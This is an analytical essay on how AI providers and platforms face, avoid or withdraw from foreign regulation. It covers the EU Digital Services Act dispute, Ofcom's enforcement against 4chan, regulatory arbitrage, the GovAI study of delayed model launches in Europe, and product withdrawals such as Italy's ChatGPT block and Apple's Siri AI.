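The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee contends that European pressure on platforms' worldwide rules restricts what Americans can say. The committee's staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), drew on documents subpoenaed from nine technology companies. The majority objected, for example, that a European Commission workshop had treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech in a training exercise. The committee had subpoenaed ten companies by the time it published *The Foreign Censorship Threat,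 Part II* (2026). The majority's summary, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), alleges that the Commission pressed platforms in more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020, and concludes that they changed their global rules as a result.

The majority describes a de facto Brussels effect but gives it a hostile name. The mechanism is plausible because platforms enforce one rulebook for most content.

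Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee dispute the premise. Their *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the Act's duty to remove illegal content with American laws on child sexual abuse material and copyright. Fact-checkers at the French broadcaster TF1 found that the second report confuses the Commission's non-binding guidelines with the binding Act, according to Particle.news' *House Judiciary Report Says EU’s DSA Reaches Beyond Europe*.

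The European Commission has repeatedly called the accusation of censorship unfounded. Two weeks after the second report, its *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that platforms made 99% of decisions under their own terms, without mentioning the committee. It also reported that users had appealed against 165 million decisions and that platforms had reversed 30% of them, and credited the Act with restoring almost 50 million posts and accounts.

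The appeals are good evidence against the charge that the Act only removes speech. The 99% figure does not rebut the majority's main claim, that the Commission got platforms to change their terms. If a platform had banned a kind of post under European pressure, the database would record each later removal as a breach of its terms, just as it would if the company had written the rule to please advertisers. The figure cannot support the majority's claim either, since most platforms had long rulebooks before the Act.

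The database is unsuited to the question in other ways. It opened in September 2023, so it has no data from before the Act. It omits the posts themselves. Its territorial field covers European countries (the sample entry in the European Commission's *API and Schema* lists codes for Portugal, Spain and Germany), so a post deleted worldwide can look the same as one hidden only in Europe.

Platforms' successive terms and conditions would be better evidence. The Commission also keeps these, and Ranucci and colleagues took the 447 documents they studied from its collection. Researchers could date each new prohibition, check whether it applied to American users, and see whether it followed a meeting or a guideline. They would still need companies' internal documents to rule out commercial motives. The committee has some of those documents, but its majority chose which to publish in support of its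 own case.

Meta's conduct in 2025 is the strongest evidence against the broad version of the claim. The Act was fully in force when Meta ended fact-checking for Americans and relaxed its hateful conduct rules worldwide, including in Europe, and European law did not stop either change. A narrower claim about particular rules at particular companies could still hold, but platforms now face pressure from both sides. A commentary from the University of Luxembourg argues that the committee's inquiry turned a complaint of lobbyists and individual critics into a formal act of the US government. A platform that applies a European rule worldwide now risks a subpoena from Washington, which gives it a new reason to limit the rule to Europe.

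## Whether AI providers can escape liability by choosing where to operate

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where a company is based or how it operates so that it falls under weaker rules while serving the same users. A provider that moves from California to Singapore and still serves teenagers in Sydney is attempting arbitrage. If it stops serving them, or never launches in Australia, that is withdrawal, which lowers its legal risk but gives up the revenue.

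An AI provider could try to limit its liability in four ways. It could move its headquarters to a lenient country, hoping that a milder law will apply. Inside the EU, it could set up in the member state whose regulator it prefers. It could serve users from a place where foreign courts and regulators cannot collect what it owes. Or it could publish its model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and leave others to run the model and face the claims.

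### Laws that follow the user

Moving headquarters rarely changes which law applies, because most of the relevant statutes depend on where the users are. The table gives each statute's test for a provider with no local office.

| Law | When it covers a provider abroad |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, or people use the system's output in the EU |
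| EU Digital Services Act | The provider offers an intermediary service in the EU and has many users there relative to the population, or targets a member state |
| UK Online Safety Act | The service has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK, or its user posts or search results pose a material risk of significant harm to people there |
| Australia's Online Safety Act | At least one user in Australia can reach material on the service |

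A company cannot avoid the AI Act by sending the work abroad, because the Act also applies when an AI system's output is used in the EU. If a German employer pays an American contractor to rank job applicants with an AI system, the Act covers the contractor even though the system never runs in Europe. The Act's recitals limit this rule to output that the provider or deployer intends for use in the EU, so an American chatbot's answer should not bring its provider under the Act just because someone later forwards it to Munich.

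The British test is less precise because the Online Safety Act does not say how many users count as a significant number. Ofcom decided that the Act covered the American message board 4chan, where British users made up 7% of visitors, according to Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom Your Case Is Legally Void*. Australia's test is the easiest to meet, though a regulator with limited staff will rarely pursue a service with only a few Australian users.

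People can also sue for defamation in the place where the words were read. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), a Melbourne businessman sued an American publisher over an article on servers in New Jersey. Australia's High Court held that publication happens where someone downloads and reads the words, so the case could go ahead in Victoria. English courts are more cautious and will hear a libel claim against an American company only if England is clearly the most appropriate place to sue, but a claim by a Leeds café whose customers are all local would meet that condition.

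A Singaporean provider that sells its chatbot to Californians can face a product liability suit in California. It can also invoke Section 230 there, because the law protects foreign as well as domestic services. A company therefore does not need an American headquarters to benefit from Section 230, but it cannot rely on that protection in a Munich court.

Location matters more in copyright law, which often depends on where someone makes a copy. Until a change in Japanese law took effect in 2010, a search engine that copied web pages on servers in Japan risked infringing copyright. *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) recounts that Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside the country and still served Japanese users. Location also helped Stability AI in London. During its 2025 trial against the company, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim that training the Stable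 Diffusion image generator had infringed its copyright, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

Hosting abroad gave much less protection to a Japanese site that faced defamation claims. Hiroyuki Nishimura, the founder of the message board 2channel, paid a company in Palo Alto $20,000 a month to host it. Japanese claimants sued Nishimura anyway and won judgments worth millions of dollars. Chander suggests that the legal risk may also have made it hard to raise money to expand abroad. In 2009 Nishimura sold the site to a Singaporean company.

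### Choosing a regulator inside the EU

A company with a base in the EU answers mainly to one national authority under the GDPR, and to one under the Digital Services Act for most of its duties. It can influence which countries' authorities these are by choosing where to put its main establishment. Many large American technology companies chose Ireland, which also offered low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce. OpenAI followed, and since February 2024 an Irish subsidiary has been responsible for the personal data of its users in the European Economic Area.

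A company's choice of regulator can change how quickly and strictly it faces enforcement, but other authorities can overrule that regulator. In December 2020 Ireland's data protection authority proposed to fine WhatsApp up to €50 million. Authorities in other countries objected, and in 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which settles such disputes, required a reassessment that raised the fine to €225 million. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission enforces the heaviest duties on the largest platforms and search engines, so OpenAI would gain little from an Irish base if the Commission designated ChatGPT's search feature as one of them.

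A provider that offers services in the EU without an establishment there must appoint a legal representative in a member state, and that state's regulator then oversees it. If the provider appoints nobody, any member state may act against it, rather than just one.

AI providers cannot avoid private claims by choosing where to operate. A Munich court ruled against Google over its AI Overviews even though Google's European headquarters are in Dublin. A German family could likewise bring a product liability claim in Germany for an injury that occurred there.

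### Judgments and fines that nobody can collect

Suppose the owner of the Leeds café wins £50,000 in London against a small Ohio company whose chatbot called the owner a thief. If the company has a British bank account, the owner can ask the court to seize the money. If all its assets are in Ohio, an Ohio court must first recognise the judgment.

The SPEECH Act of 2010 makes it difficult to enforce foreign defamation judgments in the United States. Congress passed it after a Saudi businessman won a libel case in London against Rachel Ehrenfeld, a New York author whose book had sold 23 copies in Britain. Under the Act, an American court may enforce such a judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if the defendant would also have lost in an American court. The foreign court must also have had a fair basis for jurisdiction, and a judgment against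 an interactive computer service must be consistent with Section 230.

Because English defamation law does not require proof of negligence, the SPEECH Act would let the café owner enforce an English judgment in the United States only by showing that an American court would also have found the provider liable. The provider could then argue that it took reasonable care, as OpenAI did successfully in Georgia. The Act therefore protects AI providers even if Section 230 does not cover generated text. But the Act does not apply to product liability judgments, so the family of a girl who received a dangerous eating plan could try to enforce their damages award under ordinary state law, subject to the First Amendment.

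An American ruling gives little protection to a company with assets abroad. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove another company's websites from its search results worldwide. A few months later, a federal judge in California ruled that Section 230 made the order unenforceable in the United States. The Canadian court that had issued the order refused to change it, and Google still had offices and revenue at risk in Canada.

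4chan has no such exposure. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for refusing to hand over information, plus daily penalties that eventually reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children from pornography. 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington. According to Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act*, 4chan argued, among other things, that its home state, Delaware, had claimed independence from Britain in 1776.

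Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' suit against Ofcom in September 2026. Foreign governments and their agencies are generally immune from suit in American courts, and the judge held that Ofcom's regulation was not the kind of commercial activity that forms an exception. Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that the judge objected to the forums using the lawsuit to attack Ofcom before they had anything to defend themselves against in an American court.

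The judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect the fines in the United States, but indicated that it would be difficult. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and they need not enforce foreign penalties at all. The judge's remarks do not bind other judges. Preston Byrne treats them as close to final in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), but he is 4chan's lawyer. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money".

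In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) reported that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. Some companies had registered in countries that demand little information about owners, apparently to avoid enforcement. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes a political site's account of Dawes's evidence, according to which four of the sites with unpaid fines had blocked British users and three had changed nothing.

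These results do not show that a large AI provider could ignore Ofcom. The regulator began with small, mostly foreign services that posed specific risks, and it expects larger companies to pay because they usually have assets in Britain. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have offices in London. Open refusal is unusual even among smaller services. By Byrne's count, Ofcom has sent demands to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all Byrne's clients. Many of the others may comply to protect their reputation, advertiser relations or access to British users.

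Blocking, ignoring, paying and complying also differ in what they show about arbitrage. A site that blocks British users has left the market, which protects people in Britain much as compliance would. Only the three sites that changed nothing clearly kept their British users while avoiding the law.

### American bills against foreign speech rulings

Byrne has also proposed the GRANITE Act, which would go beyond the SPEECH Act. Wyoming was the first state to introduce it formally. Its bill, the *Wyoming Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion (GRANITE) Act* (Wyoming Legislature, 2026), would have stopped the state from enforcing or cooperating with certain foreign judgments and let people sue foreign governments over censorship laws, seeking $1 million per violation. State officials who enforced a foreign order in breach of the First Amendment would have faced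 civil penalties, and Byrne had pointed to the £47 billion Britain holds in North American banks (Reason, 2026).

The Wyoming House passed the bill by 46 votes to 12, but it failed on 3 March 2026 (LegiList, *Wyoming GRANITE Act*, 2026). *The Diet GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) describes a milder version without the right to sue foreign governments, which supporters have offered to legislators in New Hampshire. Wyoming legislators have a working draft for their 2027 session that aims to stop the state from recognising foreign censorship judgments (Wyoming Legislature, *Wyoming GRANITE Act*, 2026). Nine West Virginia senators introduced a similar measure, which went to the Judiciary Committee in February (West Virginia Legislature, *Senate Bill 923*, 2026).

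A US state can do little to protect providers from foreign liability. R Street Institute's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* points out that foreign sovereign immunity, treaties and the federal government's control of foreign affairs all limit state legislation, and describes Wyoming's bill as mainly a statement of principle. A claimant would seek to enforce a foreign judgment in the state where the provider keeps its assets, so a Wyoming statute would rarely help a company with its assets in San Francisco.

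Congress could go further by passing either of two bills pending in October 2026, the federal GRANITE Act, which was before both chambers, or the HOMEFRONT Act, which was before the House. Either would remove foreign regulators' immunity in cases like 4chan's, which failed because of it. A provider with all its assets in the United States could then ignore foreign speech regulators and also sue them, but one with a London office could still lose money there.

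### Blocking orders and app stores

Regulators that cannot collect a fine can instead try to cut off a service's revenue or its access to users. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or to order internet providers and app stores to block it. These companies have local assets, so a British court can enforce its orders against them.

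The power has large gaps, which Griffiths asked Parliament to consider closing. Ofcom can seek an order only while a service is breaking the law. A site that ignores its fine but blocks British users is no longer in breach, so Ofcom cannot have it cut off until it pays. An urgent temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. The Act does not specify whether an order can extend to copies of a blocked site at new addresses without Ofcom returning to court.

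Ofcom cannot use the Online Safety Act to seek a court order blocking a chatbot that the Act does not cover, because there is no breach. For services that the Act does cover, Ofcom wrote in February 2026 that the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it was unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely, because of their effect on free expression.

Australia's regulator, eSafety, made a more direct threat on 2 March 2026, a week before its codes on chatbots took effect. After a Reuters review found that most popular AI services had announced no steps to comply, eSafety warned that it might act against "gatekeeper services such as search engines and app stores". Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) reports that Apple had already promised "reasonable methods" to stop minors downloading adult apps in Australia, and that Google declined to comment.

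The Online Safety Act lets eSafety order search engines to delete links and app stores to remove apps, but only for the most serious illegal material, which would not normally include instructions for disordered eating. However, the industry codes apply to app stores and search engines as well as chatbots, so an app store that kept distributing a non-compliant companion app could face action for breaching its own duties.

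Pressure on gatekeepers should work best against companion apps that depend on phones for customers and payments. It works less well against a chatbot that people reach by typing its address into a browser, and hardly at all against a model already on someone's computer.

In the earlier invented example, a permissive chatbot in Australia earned 8 a year but carried expected legal costs of 12, so the provider did better by leaving. A provider with no assets that an Australian court can reach can ignore the 12, and a block would cost it at most the 8. If the chance that a block starts at the beginning of the year is *b*, the permissive chatbot is worth 8(1 − *b*). A strict chatbot that loses a tenth of its revenue and faces no block is worth 7.2, so the provider chooses the strict design only if *b* is above 10%.

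A provider that cannot be made to pay fines has less reason to leave than one that must pay them. If a block would last several years, a smaller chance of one would make the strict design worthwhile. Small unpaid fines do not have this effect, so a regulator dealing with offshore providers gains more from a credible power to block them than from a higher maximum penalty.

### Publishing the weights

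When a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, so a person it harms may have to claim against someone other than the developer. If a Munich company builds a homework assistant on a free model and the assistant gives a child a dangerous eating plan, the family can claim against that company as the manufacturer, but the EU's exemption for non-commercial software may protect the model's developer. Britain's Online Safety Act regulates services, so it does not apply when a teenager runs a model on a home computer.

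The EU's AI Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, even for free. Open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but all these developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the Act's recitals, that duty applies wherever the training took place, which reduces the advantage of training in a country with looser copyright rules.

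Regulators can also target the sites that distribute models. Australia's binding standard for internet services, in force since December 2024, covers platforms that host models for download. But removing a model's weights from a platform does not delete the copies people have already made.

Publishing weights counts as arbitrage only if the developer still benefits from users in the strict country, for instance by selling hosting or support. A developer that earns nothing from them gives up that market's revenue, much as it would by withdrawing. It also can no longer geofence or correct the model. The White House's proposed protection for developers whose models other people misuse would reduce the remaining risk in American courts but would not bind courts elsewhere.

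### Whether shields affect where companies form

Liability law may affect where companies start more than where they move. Chander argues that American reforms of the 1990s helped make Silicon Valley the world's leading supplier of internet services. Section 230, a flexible copyright law and weak privacy rules made it less risky to invest in a site full of other people's posts, because a single lawsuit was less likely to destroy it.

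Japan provides the most concrete comparison. In 1997 a Tokyo court held the internet company Nifty liable for failing to delete defamatory messages, and a higher court reversed the decision only in 2001. That year Japan passed a law that protects services from liability unless there are reasonable grounds to think they could have known of the violation. In 2004 Japanese police arrested the programmer Isamu Kaneko over illegal copying by users of Kaneko's file-sharing program. After a lower court convicted Kaneko in 2006, one researcher told worried students to release their software overseas. The Supreme Court cleared Kaneko in 2011.

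Chander argues that American officials deliberately reduced legal risks, while officials in other advanced countries did not. This is his answer to the possible objection that his thesis is trivial because every successful industry needs the law not to forbid it. But Section 230 cannot explain why companies gathered in California, since it also applies in Boston. *The Legal and Institutional Foundations of Silicon Valley's Technological Innovation* (Stone, 2021) reviews research that credits business culture and close ties with universities, among other factors. The law professor Ronald Gilson points to California's refusal to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, which lets knowledge spread between companies.

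These explanations do not refute Chander's thesis, because he compares countries rather than regions, but they make it hard to measure how much law mattered. America also had a large single-language market and far more venture capital. China's Tencent and Alibaba became giants under much stricter liability, though most American rivals were shut out. Chander combines liability with copyright and privacy law, so even if law was decisive, the article cannot show how much Section 230 contributed. Google helped fund the research, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not make it wrong.

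*Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) measures the effect of a single legal change. The cable company Cablevision wanted to let customers record television programmes on its remote servers. A court held in 2007 that this infringed copyright, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in August 2008. The reversal reduced the legal risk for cloud computing companies, which store customers' files in a similar way. French and German courts ruled against comparable recording services around the same time.

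Lerner and Rafert compared venture capital investment in cloud companies before and after the American ruling, using European investment to control for general trends. They estimate that the American ruling, together with the French and German ones, brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. Shares in the 25 listed companies with cloud businesses also gained between 1.2% and 1.4% more than expected around the appeal decision.

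The raw figures suggest a smaller effect than the estimate does. Average quarterly investment rose by 41% in the United States, from $131.0 million to $184.7 million, and by 27% in the EU, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million. If American investment had grown at the European rate, it would have been about $18 million a quarter lower, or $180 million over the whole period. Even the full American rise comes to $537 million. The larger estimate therefore depends on the assumption that American cloud investment would otherwise have fallen. That is plausible during a financial crisis, and the study allows for it by measuring cloud investment as a share of all investment in information technology.

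The European evidence is thinner. The dataset shows no venture investment in French or German cloud companies in the years just before those countries' rulings, so investment could fall only relative to other EU countries. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, paid for part of the research. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether society gained, since film studios may have invested less.

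The study still identifies a mechanism that could operate in AI, which is investors' fear of liability. Record companies had sued the investors behind the file-sharing service Napster, who settled for more than $100 million by one estimate, and other investors became wary of similar start-ups. An investor who fears paying for a chatbot's mistakes might likewise prefer a company that launches in a market with less liability risk. But the Cablevision case concerned copyright, and American law gives AI start-ups less of an advantage on liability, because Section 230 probably does not cover answers a model generates itself.

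Both studies also concern investment and company formation, so neither shows established companies moving. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) considers how companies and governments would respond strategically as countries regulate AI, and argues that countries must trade off arbitrage against fragmentation. If countries leave gaps between their rules, companies can exploit them. If each country closes the gaps by regulating everyone who serves its residents, providers face many conflicting rules. Groups of countries with similar interests may agree on common standards, although rivalry over AI could push them towards isolation instead.

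The territorial tests suggest that governments have mostly chosen to accept fragmented rules rather than let companies choose their jurisdiction, at least in the law as written. The article draws its examples from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, not from cases of AI companies changing countries to avoid liability claims. Neither Chander nor Lerner and Rafert document such a move.

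Well-known relocations had stated or likely causes other than liability law. When Elon Musk announced in 2024 that X would move its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas, he cited a California law about pupils' gender identity. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, at a time of American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. X's terms of service also require users to bring disputes in Texas courts, which a company can do without relocating. But the clause binds only people who accepted the terms, so a café owner who never used Grok could still sue elsewhere.

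## AI products withheld or altered by country

AI companies launch some products late, or never, in countries whose laws worry them, though they seldom move abroad to escape a law. The largest count of these late and missing launches is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 large language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared access in the EU and the UK with access in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason when a model came late or not at all.

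### How often models reach Europe late

The four companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26), so the study's total of 68 cases seems to count a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both. The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially for training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more difficulty than text models.

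Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model at the time. The researchers checked who had access to whichever model led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Britain never had to wait for the leading model. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic withheld Claude 3 Opus from its web app there in 2024. European developers could still use the model from the first day through its API, which lets other software connect to it.

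The difference between the app and the API suggests that Anthropic was worried about the consumer service, not the model. A European business that builds on the API usually decides why and how to process its customers' data, so it takes on most of the duties under the GDPR. Anthropic has those duties when people use its own app.

The gap between the EU and the UK is also informative because Britain kept the GDPR almost word for word when it left. The study attributes the gap to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the rules apply to language models. Market size alone would lead to the opposite gap, since a company should put up with more trouble to reach the EU than the much smaller UK. Language may account for part of the gap, since a company whose model works best in English can launch in Britain with little extra work.

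Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in either place. The researchers suggest the companies had turned from research groups into businesses with compliance staff and a reason to sell everywhere. Regulators had also clarified some of the rules by then.

The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act, or any regulation other than data protection law, had caused a delay. So far this is weak evidence about the AI Act's effects, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, overlapping with only the last ten months of the dataset, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It is even weaker evidence about liability law, because a company that holds a product back for fear of lawsuits has no reason to say so, and the admission could help a claimant in another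 country.

Relying on public sources can also inflate the number of cases attributed to regulation. If a company blames European law in a press release, its delay may be classified as regulatory even if the software was not ready. The researchers call their attributions tentative, and the 56 cases are best read as those in which regulation is the most plausible public explanation.

Counts of available models miss delays to individual features. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU and Britain at the end of February 2025, about eleven weeks after its American launch. That April, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, but at first not in the EU or Britain. Jackson (2025), in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, reported that Google's AI Overviews had reached only eight member states by then, nine months after the American launch.

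The dataset also excludes Apple, xAI and the small companies that run companion apps. If a company weakened a model for everyone to satisfy one country, the model would appear in the data as an ordinary simultaneous release.

### Privacy law in Italy and at Meta

In the spring of 2023 Italy became the first Western country to block ChatGPT. Its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, that nothing kept out children under 13, and that ChatGPT gave false information about people. A software fault had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

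OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April 2023 with an age question at sign-up, a fuller privacy notice, and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. The complaint had concerned the training data, which is the hardest layer to vary by country, but the settlement mainly changed the layers that are easiest to vary and left the model the same.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, made one demand that came close to defamation law. It wanted people who had never used ChatGPT to be able to correct false statements about themselves. OpenAI replied that correction was not yet technically possible and offered deletion instead. A café owner whom ChatGPT wrongly called a thief could have had the accusation deleted but would not have received damages.

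In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers. They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Google searches and traffic data showed increased use of tools for getting around internet blocks, which probably explains some of the recovery.

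It is uncertain how large the loss was, or whether there was one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by the same economists, widened the sample to more than 36,000 programmers. It found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. Jeremy Bertomeu and co-authors estimated from share prices that the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI earned returns about 9% lower than other companies during the block. That gap seems too large for a four-week interruption that employees could avoid with a VPN, unless investors expected the block to last or spread.

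In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek about its use of personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered a block, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. OpenAI, by contrast, had negotiated its return to Italy within a month of an earlier Garante order, perhaps because it had more European revenue to protect.

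Meta has the worst record in the GovAI study, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and about 15% in the UK. Meta wanted to train on its users' posts, which the other three companies mostly could not do. It paused that plan in Europe in June 2024 after the Irish regulator objected, then restarted in Britain that autumn and in the EU only in May 2025. This eight-month gap illustrates the slower clarification that the study describes. Jackson reports that Meta's assistant for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States, without the image features Americans had.

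Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models released in April 2025, gave no rights to companies based in the EU or individuals living there, because the models could process images as well as text. People in the EU could still use products that others had built on the models. An American company could therefore build a homework assistant on Llama 4 and sell it in Munich, but a Munich company could not build the same assistant. The licence restricted use based on the developer's location, whereas the laws covered so far mostly apply based on the user's location.

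After the Irish regulator took it to court, X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok. X removed the posts from the training data for its only model instead of training a separate European one, so users outside the EU also get a Grok trained without them. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's expectation that rules on training spread to other countries. The effect on the answers those users get is probably too small for anyone to notice.

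### Safety duties and small companies

The companies that left a country over safety rules were mostly small. In October 2025, Australia's regulator, eSafety, questioned four AI companion services, and one of them, Chub AI, responded by blocking access from Australia. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, from July to September 2025 Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff or moderators, did not check what users typed for signs of self-harm, and had not tested all of its models for dangerous behaviour.

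Chub AI left the market before anyone fined it. The notice only required it to answer questions about government expectations that are not themselves enforceable. But the binding codes were due in March 2026, and Chub AI, which had no moderators, would have had to build nearly everything they required.

Chub AI's Australian audience was small, at least among children. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 and found that 0.4% had ever used it, or about 10,000 children if the sample is representative. Character.AI, which 5% had used, stayed in Australia and added age checks. Nomi, which 0.3% had used, had no safety staff, like Chub AI, but it stayed and promised to improve its age checks. Chai ended free chats and now requires a paid subscription. Four companies are too few to test a theory, but Nomi's choice shows that audience size alone does not determine whether a company stays.

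eSafety described the improvements and the withdrawal alike as positive developments. From the regulator's point of view this makes sense, since a service that children cannot reach cannot harm them. It also means that a company like Chub AI gains no influence by threatening to go. Adults who used the service lawfully lost it as well, while a teenager with a VPN may still get in.

A week before the codes took effect, Reuters examined the 50 most popular text-based AI products by typing in requests for restricted material, reading the companies' policies and asking them for comment. Nine products had introduced or announced age checks. Another 11 either filtered restricted content for everyone or planned to block users in Australia, and the other 30 had taken no visible steps. Three-quarters of the companion chatbots had no working or planned filter or age check.

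Most of the large assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, had begun to comply, but Grok had neither age checks nor text filters. The review does not separate filtering from blocking, so it cannot show how many companies withdrew. One that did, HammerAI, told Reuters that it would block Australia "initially", possibly to buy time to find out what compliance would cost. Products other than the large assistants usually went on serving Australians as before, which a company without local assets can often do at little risk.

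Civitai is an American site, similar to a traditional hosting service, where people share AI-generated images and downloadable image models. It closed to UK users at the end of 24 July 2025, as the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect. In a notice reproduced in *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, the company attributed the closure to biometric age checks, complicated risk assessments and personal liability for staff. The company had looked into complying and decided that this was not feasible.

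The notice makes the Act sound harsher than it is. Ofcom accepts several kinds of age check that involve no biometrics, including credit card checks, and criminal liability falls mainly on senior managers whose company obstructs the regulator or defies its orders. A small company still has to pay someone to find this out. The operator of JanitorAI, a site for role-play with AI characters, announced a block for the same day and admitted having thought the Act was about content moderation, without realising how much else it required, according to airhangerf15's *JanitorAI Blocks UK Access Due to UK's Online Safety Act*.

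Britain's hosting shield protected Civitai from most claims over what users uploaded but did not cover its safety duties, so stronger protection from those claims would not have changed its decision.

Ofcom keeps sites on a watchlist after they restrict British access (Ofcom, 2025). Blocking has also continued outside AI. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's running record, notes that Ofcom contacted 25 high-risk adult and messaging services in a programme it opened in September 2026. Several adopted a system that recognises known intimate images, and several others blocked British users.

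X kept Grok available in Britain but altered it. After the scandal over sexual deepfakes in January 2026, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for any user worldwide. It also said it would block people from generating pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear wherever such pictures are illegal.

The geofence left X to decide where the images were illegal. This is hard even for lawyers to determine, because the law in many countries depends on consent or on whether anyone shares the picture. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok rather than wait for X to decide. Ofcom welcomed X's measures but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026). California and several regulators elsewhere also opened inquiries, so the worldwide change can't be attributed to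 any single country's law.

State laws in the US can also lead companies to withdraw AI products. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Slingshot AI stopped offering its mental health chatbot, Ash, in Illinois and urged people there to write to their legislators. The makers of Earkick, a similar app, instead stopped calling their chatbot an empathetic AI counsellor and now call it a chatbot for self-care.

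General AI assistants remained available in Illinois, though many people confide in them about the same problems they might take to a therapy app. The law applies to services offered as therapy, so whether a product has to leave the state can depend on how it is advertised. The provider of a general chatbot can avoid advertising it as therapy, but a specialised therapy app has no other business in the state.

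### Apple's assistant and the Digital Markets Act

The best-known product missing from Europe in 2026 is Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt voice assistant. Apple announced on 8 June that EU customers would not get it on iPhones or iPads, and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). Under this competition law, the European Commission can designate the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", which must give rivals access to the functions their own products use. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) argues that this access would let any rival assistant read a user's messages, make purchases and control other apps without adequate protection.

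Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rival assistants reach these functions safely. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the Act stops Apple from launching new products and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption.

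Under Apple's plan, Siri AI would have had its capabilities from launch, while competitors waited up to 18 months for theirs. Apple regards this as a schedule, but for a rival it would have been an exemption during the months when people choose which assistant to use.

According to Apple's announcement, Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on the iPhone. The Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the Digital Markets Act, but not those of the Mac and Vision Pro. The GDPR, the AI Act and national liability laws apply equally to all four devices, and an assistant can falsely accuse someone of theft or write a dangerous eating plan on a Mac as easily as on a phone. Liability and safety law therefore cannot explain why the iPhone version is missing.

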